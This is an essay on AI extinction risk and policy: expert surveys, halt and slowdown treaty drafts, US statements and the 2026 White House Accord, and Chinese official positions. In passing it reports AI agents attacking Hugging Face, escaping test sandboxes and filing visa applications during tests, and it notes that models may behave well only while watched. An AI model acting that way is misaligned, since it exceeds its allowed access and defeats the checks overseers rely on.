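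Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger and the lack of a plan, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Hubinger can argue that someone has to look for a solution at the companies that will otherwise go ahead without one. Coxon can answer that every careful person who stays makes the race a little more respectable, and that his own job was to make models more capable. The difference between their jobs probably matters, because a pretraining researcher who quits removes some effort from the race, whereas an alignment researcher who quits may only make it more dangerous. Amodei published his plan for a slowdown four days after Coxon's announcement.

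### What happens when someone asks thousands of researchers

Individual statements show the views of people who chose to speak. Surveys should be more representative, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are worded.

For an early survey, now mainly of historical interest, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The experts expected superintelligence within 30 years of AI that could do most human jobs. On average, they gave about a one in three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The average chance of an extremely bad outcome was 18% across all four groups but only 8% among the most-cited researchers in the field. Two of the other groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, where people are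 more likely to take the idea seriously.

AI Impacts, a research group, tried to avoid this problem by writing to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues. In 2023 it contacted around 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. It randomly gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

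| What might cause that outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from all causes together. But the people who saw the narrower question gave a median twice as high, probably because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The time limit made no difference to the median, so either researchers expect nearly all the danger to come this century or many of them paid little attention to the date. None of the three answers is an estimate of extinction alone, because the questions also covered disempowerment, which people could survive.

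Other changes in wording can have much larger effects. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and would probably be swayed less, but a gap that large is a good reason not to treat 5% and 10% as precise.

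Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He argued that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many skeptics did the same, the survey's estimates of the risk would be too high.

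AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. It also cites a very small informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of the people who didn't take part stayed away because of their opinions. If that share is right, all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-participants think much like those who took part, then the true median would be near the 45th percentile of the actual answers. AI Impacts says that percentile is still 5% on its extinction questions, so refusals like Dietterich's could hardly change the median by themselves.

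This doesn't answer his complaint about the questions. AI Impacts points out that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given little thought to the subject, which shows that the result didn't come from those who were already strongly worried. But people who have barely thought about a subject are also the most likely to be influenced by the question itself.

To avoid prompting particular answers, researchers at University College London asked an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025) that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, 4% mentioned alignment or control, and 10.6% mentioned malicious use. Karanam concluded that researchers are mostly not preoccupied with extinction. AI Impacts gives a response rate of only 4% for what appears to be the same survey.

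The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The London question measures what people are thinking about, while the AI Impacts question measures the probability they give when asked for a number. Neither result supports the claim that researchers in general expect extinction, or that they dismiss it.

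Both surveys are also getting old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but listed the results only as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 human estimates for comparison. A newer poll, from February 2026, covers only 59 leaders and thinkers who work on AI safety and existential risk. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They chose that work largely because they think the risk is high, so their median is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks.

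Kauk put the first AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the danger may conclude that experts agree on about 10%, when their estimates vary widely.

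### A halt or a slow climb

Two groups that think the risk is high have written detailed plans for an agreement between states. Scher and colleagues wrote a draft treaty, published by MIRI in November 2025, that would stop progress toward superintelligence until people can build it safely. They think this might take decades. In July 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose 2025 scenario "AI 2027" attracted wide attention, proposed letting progress continue slowly and delaying superintelligence to 2040. The first plan is level 4 on the five-step scale, and the second is level 3.

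Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Each could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other, so neither would have to trust an international inspectorate. Other countries could join in return for security and access to AI, and the coalition could impose sanctions on those that refused. Scher and colleagues think this global reach is essential because they estimate that a deal binding only the two powers would fail when the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

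The coalition would first find the world's advanced chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then stay with the chips to check whether their owners were running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this monitoring. As described earlier, the draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision from 10²² upward.

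A fixed limit becomes less strict over time because training methods improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce as good a model as 9 × 10²⁴ operations did at the start, which is more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 needed. The draft's ban on some research therefore matters as much as the limit.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. A body that monitors computing everywhere could also help an authoritarian government, though they think the present race carries a greater risk of that. They argue that racing to superintelligence is worse than any of these. That follows if a halt would work and the risk is anywhere near 10%, but it won't persuade someone who shares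 LeCun's much lower estimate.

They concede that the political will does not exist, which is the main objection to feasibility. They hope to have a text ready for when leaders want one, and they describe stages through which governments could approach it. Delay has its own risks, because chips will spread and methods will improve. They thought in 2025 that the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but they did not promise that it would still be sufficient years later.

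According to Axios' *First look*, the July plan's six authors think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. They want a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with several companies in several countries making progress over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Companies would disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work.

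Spreading the work around would make it harder for one company or country to use superintelligence to dominate the rest. But a company that reveals its training methods also helps all its slower competitors catch up, including any outside the agreement. MIRI wants to keep such methods from advancing at all. A halt is also easier to verify than a slowdown, because any training run above the limit breaks the rule, while inspectors of a slowdown have to determine how fast is too fast. Under the July plan, though, companies could keep improving their products, which should make the plan much easier for them and their governments to accept.

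The plans would also end differently. MIRI's plan sets a condition for ending the halt but no date, so the halt could last long after the danger had passed if the parties never agreed that it had. The July plan, as Axios describes it, would end in 2040, and alignment researchers might not be ready by then.

Axios cited a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only recently come around to AI safety, and tension with China as obstacles to the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, answered that it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. This justifies publishing the plan, because governments can't take up a proposal that nobody has made, but it doesn't make the plan more feasible.

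### The same 10%, two different remedies

Scher and Hinton both start from a risk of around 10%. Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and conclude that development has to halt. Hinton said in an interview on October 6, 2026, that AI development can't and shouldn't stop, because AI is too valuable in science, medicine and education and the economic interests behind it are too strong. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reported that he wants governments to treat frontier models like new drugs, requiring companies to prove to an independent regulator that their models are safe before selling them. He thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare.

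Hinton differs from Scher and colleagues partly over how much AI's benefits are worth, but more over whether a regulator could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A drug regulator can rely on trials because a drug can't detect that it is being tested, but a capable model might, and could behave well until the test is over. Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. If they are right, an honest regulator would have to refuse every sufficiently powerful model, and Hinton's system would amount to the halt they propose.

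Drug regulation also begins earlier than Hinton's comparison suggests. In the United States, a company needs the regulator's permission to test a new drug on people, as well as to sell it. The equivalent for AI would be permission to train or test a powerful model. What OpenAI's agents did during a test suggests that some of the danger arises at this stage.

Hinton also signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. He can want AI development to continue and superintelligence to be delayed without contradicting himself, as long as the two can be distinguished. The companies are trying to reach both by improving the same models, so a regulator would have to decide where to draw the line.

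Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction might still support a halt for other reasons. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and instability between states. A researcher's p(doom) is therefore a poor predictor of which treaty, if any, they would support.

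## What have US presidents and officials said?

In 2023, President Joe Biden required AI companies to report to the government. Donald Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office. On September 10, 2026, Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. On September 29, he signed a safety accord with six of the largest AI companies.

### Biden, Harris and the word "existential"

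In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a non-binding promise to Biden to test their models before release, partly with outside experts. On October 30 Biden issued an executive order that required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share safety test results. The order relied on a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The order's threshold was 100 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and companies that crossed it could continue training.

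The order covered models that could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and models that could evade human control through deception. It did not mention extinction. Biden also told officials to work with other countries on common standards, which is level 2 on the five-step scale.

Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris acknowledged in a speech in London that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed weapons could endanger humanity's existence, but she argued that other harms feel existential too. Her examples were an older man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, and a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs.

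Neither example is an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. Harris reasonably wanted governments to deal with present harms as well as future ones, but when she calls AI "existential", she could mean that it threatens humanity's survival or that it could cause an insurance dispute. Quoting her use of the word is therefore weak evidence that she was concerned about extinction.

### Trump, Vance and Kratsios before 2026

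Trump sounded more alarmed than Biden during the 2024 campaign. In a Fox Business interview that February, he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". He was thinking mainly of fake videos, and had seen one in which he appeared to endorse a product. In June he told the podcaster Logan Paul that a faked video of a president could start a war. He also mentioned people who think AI will take over the human race, but didn't say whether he agreed.

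A month later the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, the main federal rule on AI, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025. So he was campaigning against the order at the same time as he was calling AI dangerous.

Vice President JD Vance gave the new administration's first major speech on AI at a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. The United States refused to sign the summit's final declaration. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company.

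Vance was less certain three months later. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States should pause AI if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know. He said China might not pause, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to AI that China controlled. He had also read "AI 2027", the scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which an AI race ends badly.

Good evidence that China had paused would remove Vance's concern that China might not pause, but not his concern that regulation could kill the industry. He did not propose trying to get such evidence.

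The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the title "Winning the Race", set out the administration's overall strategy. It called for less regulation and for resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies that deal with AI. Although the administration opposed almost every new restriction on frontier models at the time, the plan also called for federal experts to test them for national security risks, such as help with biological weapons.

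On September 23, 2025, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The proposal addressed a gap in the convention, which has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. It does not fit on the scale, which measures limits on AI, because it would use AI to enforce a limit on biological weapons. But it overlaps with the deal that Amodei considers most feasible, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, because inspectors would look for the same laboratories under both.

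Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke to the Security Council the next day. He said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". That position rules out an inspectorate like the one Altman proposed in 2023, but it leaves room for agreements that the United States negotiates directly with another country, so the speech alone isn't enough to put the administration at level 0. A year later the United States agreed to an AI incident channel with China, which is level 1.

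### September 2026, day by day

On September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters in Dallas asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned instead that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it lost the AI race. He thought it was about a year ahead of China.

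That estimate supports Amodei's case more than Trump's, because a one-year lead would allow twice as long a slowdown as the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues guessed. Trump could reply, without contradicting himself, that he wants to keep the lead and not use it up, but then no lead would ever be long enough to justify a slowdown.

On Sunday, September 13, the day after Amodei published his plan, Trump spoke at his golf course in Doonbeg, Ireland, and blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026) presented this as an attack on people who wanted companies to slow down. But Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) reported that he began the same answer with "We could put guardrails, we can do this and that."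 That remark, which most headlines left out, was the first sign of what he did at the end of the month.

On Monday, September 14, Trump published three posts on Truth Social, which *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes at length. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also wrote that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things, and that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He called the opposition to AI and data centers a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. He claimed that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies. It was the third day in a row that he had pushed back against calls for safety rules, according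 to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026).

Beneath the insults, the argument in the posts is that new law would add little if the president can already stop a company that behaves dangerously. Existing powers do cover fraud, hacking and exports, but they are much weaker against a company that has broken no law and is training a model it doesn't fully understand, which is the situation that worried Amodei. The argument also relies on the president being strong and smart, which may change at the next election.

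By Tuesday, September 15, Trump was calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and had made the dispute over safety personal, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). On September 24, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that his allies were trying to make Amodei the public face of AI doom. Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington the same day.

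By Monday, September 28, Trump had invited Amodei to a private dinner at the White House. Berkowitz (2026) described in *AI's man of the moment* how quickly Amodei had gone from the target of a smear campaign to the president's guest.

On Tuesday, September 29, Trump met more than a dozen technology executives at the White House, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told Semafor that "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*).

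### What the companies promised

The signers were Amodei, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The text takes up a single page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
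2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In Mascellino's summary, they accepted that it "may eventually make sense" to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

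The first layer is surprisingly broad for an administration that had spent the month attacking safety advocates. The Accord covers training as well as release, whereas the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July would mainly test models shortly before release. A promise that applied only at release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Three of the signers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed cases in which a model got out of its test environment, which probably explains the wording about unintended access.

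Enforcement is the Accord's weak part. Trump called it "morally binding", and it creates no new legal requirement. Auditors report to the company's own board, and the text sets no penalty for a company whose auditor finds that its controls don't work. Five of the six companies (all except xAI) had made similar voluntary promises to Biden in 2023, so outside testing was not new to them. The internal audit team and the board committee go further than the 2023 promises.

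A voluntary promise can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and it might have grounds to do so if a company advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it. But the commission would have to show that consumers were misled about something that mattered to them, which would be difficult if the company's failure to comply involved a model that no customer had used.

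Nothing in the Accord slows development or involves another country, so it has no level on the scale. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) thought Sacks was treating the job as done.

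### Auditors, deadlines and a task force

Within days, the White House set up a body to follow this up, the Super Intelligence Force. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that the force would have 120 days to describe the technology's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days began that weekend, its report is due around January 31, 2027.

The task force almost immediately had an accident at Anthropic to deal with. One of the company's models submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman, and the task force responded with its first "action" (quotation marks in the original; Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Two days later, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted a charter.

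The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, met the six companies. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) lists what they agreed to. The third column gives the main question each promise leaves open.

| Deadline | Commitment | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | What the team can do if it finds a problem |
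| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor has to finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls | How soon the controls have to work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to take place |

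The dates make the Accord easier to check. On January 1 anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that can't name one will have broken its word. Oddly, though, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards, so an auditor may have nothing definite to audit against for the first few weeks. If each company writes its own standards, a clean report will show only that the company followed them.

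The choice of auditor matters for the same reason. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who audits the AI auditors and described a "giant loophole" in the deal (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but her question is a good one. Financial auditors work to published accounting standards and can lose their licenses. AI evaluation is a much newer field, and a company that picks and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one.

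According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wants the controls to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". The US government now officially asks companies to check for misalignment, which is the first step in the argument for extinction risk, although the president dismisses the last step. Someone can hold both views, since a model that breaks into a database is a problem even when it doesn't threaten anyone's life.

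### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he thought would hurt start-ups. Vance had voiced the same suspicion about companies that ask for regulation in a speech in Paris, without naming any. Axios reported that Sacks also called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture.

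Amodei replied to the first accusation within a week. He said that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its main requirements, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. A company trying to crush small competitors would be unlikely to support a law with that exemption. His November proposals are even harder to explain as regulatory capture, because they leave room for stricter state laws and keep liability in place.

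That reply addresses start-ups but not every form of capture. A company can also gain by shaping the rules that apply to its large rivals, or by persuading customers and officials that it is the responsible one. The suspicion extends beyond Trump's side. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs regulation, but also that the public should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

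By this standard the Accord, which Sacks praised, deserves at least as much suspicion as Amodei's plan. Six of the industry's richest companies agreed to meet regularly and write their own safety standards. Start-ups can ignore the standards as long as they are voluntary. But if Congress later makes them law, as the signers suggested it might, small companies will have to follow rules that their biggest competitors wrote.

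### Congress

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has asked for more than any other official discussed here. He praised the industry's call for a slowdown in September 2026 but said it was "not enough", comparing it to easing off the gas instead of braking when heading for a cliff. He wanted Trump and Xi to "negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence", Information Age reported. That is level 4, and unlike the signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement, he specified a treaty. He and Representative Greg Casar also introduced the bill for a domestic ban that Amodei opposed. The bill and the treaty depend on each other, since a ban in one country would leave the others free to go ahead, and the United States could hardly ask China to accept a prohibition that it had not adopted itself.

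Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, have the longest bipartisan partnership on AI. At the 2023 hearing with Altman, Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. That September, the two senators published an outline for a law that would have an independent body license the most advanced models. They continued to support prior approval after Altman had stopped.

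Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control and use by hostile states. It would bar developers from deploying a system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill would make compulsory what Trump accepted as a voluntary promise a year later. It covers only the United States, but an American testing program would give negotiators something to offer other countries.

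In April 2023 the Democrats Edward Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck also proposed a narrower limit, a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in 2024. Such a rule is level 2 when states agree on it, and it is popular partly because AI companies lose nothing by it.

Republicans in Congress have not always followed the White House on AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although the administration's allies wanted the ban. That December, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

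Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, is closer to Trump. On the day of the Accord, he told reporters that it would bring "robust internal controls" and outside review. He also mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short, but the published text contains none. He promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", which could mean passing legislation or just paying attention. Constantin had reported earlier in the month that some lawmakers were already proposing new rules.

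### Did the administration reverse itself?

Trump went from no concerns on September 10 to four layers of safety controls on September 29, with the man he had mocked as a "perfect little angel" signing beside him. One interpretation is that he gave in, and another is that he has always opposed limits on AI but never objected to companies checking themselves.

In the first half of September he rejected a slowdown, new legal restrictions and the prediction of extinction, and the Accord contains none of them. On the day he signed it, he also vowed not to "stifle" the technology. The one direct contradiction is that he praised auditors and board committees two weeks after posting that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. That post was a boast on social media, so it is weak evidence of a policy.

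If the second reading is right, we would also expect the administration to have accepted voluntary checks before September, and it did. The 2025 plan called for federal testing of frontier models. In August 2026, a month before the dispute, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process between the White House and the companies that could influence how they develop advanced AI. Many details of the process were confidential. Trump's remark in Doonbeg that "we could put guardrails" also fits this pattern.

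The second reading is therefore better on policy, with two qualifications. First, "always" is too strong for what Trump has said about danger, since he called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing there was in 2024 and dismissed the warnings in 2026. He was mostly talking about fake videos in 2024 and extinction in 2026, so he may not have changed his mind about either. Second, the Accord made an informal practice public, gave it a task force and eventually gave it dates. The administration now wants voters to see it doing more about safety, and this change came five weeks before midterm elections in which, as Edelson noted, AI had become a burning issue.

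Support for making the controls compulsory would be much better evidence of a reversal. On September 29, Trump instead asked Congress for a law making "Super Intelligence" the official name for AI.

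## What have China's leaders said, and what have they agreed with the United States?

Five days before Trump signed the Accord with American companies, Xi Jinping said at the White House that both countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of openness to boundaries, and contrasted it with Trump's post that day about keeping AI "exactly where it is". But Chinese officials had been using almost the same phrase since 2023. Their descriptions of the danger have become much more alarming since then, but their proposals have hardly changed.

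### Whose words count?

Xi's own words carry the most weight in China, because officials at every level have to treat them as guidance. A decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee is an instruction to the whole government. A diplomatic initiative states official foreign policy but may not change domestic rules. Essays in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, explain the Party's thinking to officials but are not decisions. Regulators' frameworks are mostly technical guidance.

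In the table, a dash means that the speaker or text made no clear request for an agreement between states.

| Date | Text or speech | Authority | Danger described | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Official foreign policy | Loss of human control, misuse | 2 |
| July 2024 | Central Committee decision | Instruction to the government | AI safety, undefined | – |
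| September 2024–2026 | Three AI safety frameworks | Regulator's guidance | AI that seeks power | – |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | One of China's seven top leaders | Disorderly competition | – |
| July 2025 | Proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization | The premier, Li Qiang | Fragmented rules, unequal access | 1 or 2 |
| September 2026 | Xi at the White House | The highest | Loss of human control | – |
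| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | Party journal | A threat to human survival | 1 or 2 |

### "Under human control" since 2023

China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure program, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in a Chinese university journal. The initiative called for testing AI systems according to their risk, for developers to keep AI under human control, and for United Nations talks on an international body to govern AI. It also opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups of countries. South China University of Technology summarizes this as opposing "technological hegemony", which in Chinese official language usually means American power. So from the start, China has combined its case for AI safety with a complaint about the United States.

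In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, alongside biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Chinese word it used, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so an official could read the instruction as a call to prevent AI from escaping control, to stop it from spreading banned political content, or to keep foreign hackers out. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had foreign hacking in mind on September 13, 2026, when he warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. An English translation that says "AI safety" can therefore make a Chinese text sound closer to Amodei's worries than it is.

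In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Zhang Xin (2025) quoted this in an opinion piece for the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, and said the risks range from biased algorithms to the technology getting out of control.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had gone further at Davos that January. He warned that disorderly competition between countries over AI could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He also compared AI to a car on an expressway, which needs working brakes so that the driver can accelerate with confidence.

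In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. He worried that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A year later, when Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China and 28 other countries founded the organization, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026). The organization gives Beijing a forum in which the United States has no veto. But an agreement on the pace of AI development has to include the countries that build frontier models, and nearly all of those models built outside China are American.

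### Loss of control and human survival

The clearest early warnings came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In September 2024, experts working under its guidance wrote in a safety framework that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence as the first step in this sequence. A later commentary on the regulator's website said the framework aimed to prevent a loss of control that would threaten human survival and development, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The third version, from September 2026, added that AI was already showing a "self-accelerating trend".

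This is the first half of the argument for extinction risk. Chinese regulators described it in official guidance before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before most American officials would discuss it.

After that attack, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website signed Zhong Yan (2026) retold Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the planet into paper clips because nobody gave it any other goal. It also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and contrasted this with Yann LeCun's doubts. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real. He blamed the American preference for markets over safety, but also criticized Europe for regulating too strictly, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

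The journal itself went further on November 16, 2026. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay signed Qing Yuan (2026), said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not intend, and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some Chinese readers understand the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

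The commentary on the regulator's website had already made the claim about survival, but officials were now reading it in the Party's main journal for the first time. The warning is only one sentence in a long essay. It comes after passages on deepfakes, attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay then turns to inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of venture investment in the industry.

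The sentence on survival seems to have been deliberate, because *Qiushi*'s website kept it in an extract published eleven days later that left out the proposed remedies. Those remedies are modest, and start with countries building trust by working together on "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing also calls for red lines, but doesn't name any, and argues against imposing one model of regulation on every country. Qing accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to split the AI supply chain, and says the resulting distrust has held back work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

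So Qing accepts a premise that would justify level 3 or 4 but asks only for level 1 or 2, as many Western leaders do. The essay is therefore not evidence that China wants a slowdown.

### The thin record of Chinese companies

No Chinese chief executive appears to have published anything like Amodei's essays. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, reviewed the warnings from American laboratories and concluded that China was not writing the same ones. The Chinese record consists mostly of passing remarks and technical papers.

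In 2026, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks Americans were debating. He acknowledged a need for balance, but suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Speeding up for that reason would be reckless, because the first failure might be much worse than a break-in at Hugging Face. Xu may be right that a company learns about some dangers only by building the systems that cause them, but Chinese companies can also learn from American failures.

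Xu's premise is also out of date. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that the behavior of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

Some Chinese companies say they want self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising not to develop a model if the company could not keep severe risks below a set threshold. A self-training model would be a good test of that promise, although Zhipu chooses the threshold itself.

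jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. One exception is Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who said in September 2025 that AGI was only the starting point and superintelligence was the goal. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thorbecke cites, argues that China is further along with self-improvement than many Westerners realize, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

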